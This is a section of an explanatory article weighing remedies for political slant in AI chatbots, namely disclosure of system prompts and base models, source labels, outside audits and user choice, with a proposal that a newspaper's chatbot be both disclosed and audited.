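### Which remedies would help?

Disclosure is easy and works best against a slant added on purpose. Publishing Arya's system prompt would have shown users which beliefs it was meant to express, and naming the base model would have alerted Abeja's customers to its Chinese origin. Disclosure is less useful when training has unexpected effects. Few people who read the economics answers that Graham and colleagues used would predict that training on them could change a model's answers about crime.

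Labels on sources could help when a slant comes from retrieval. In NewsGuard's election audit, a short label beside each link would have warned readers about the partisan sites. But somebody has to rate the sources, and people will dispute the ratings. Labels also cannot show which articles the search missed.

An outside audit measures a model's answers, so it can detect a slant whatever its cause. It needs varied questions and a published scoring method, since the word limit alone changed The Washington Post's result considerably. Auditors also have to repeat their tests when a model changes and include accounts with a conversation history.

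Andrew Hall suggested letting people choose among openly slanted tools, which would avoid making one institution define neutrality for everyone. He worried, though, that people would hear only what they already believe. A tool may also be mislabeled, as Arya's answers in the Post's test suggest. And choice does little for an employee who has to use whatever assistant the company bought.

A newspaper could combine disclosure with an audit. The left-leaning paper that opposes fuel subsidies could publish its position on 40 issues, name its chatbot's base model and describe how it tuned the model. An outside group could then ask the chatbot about each issue in several ways and publish how often its answers matched the paper's positions. Readers would learn what the chatbot is supposed to argue and whether it does.
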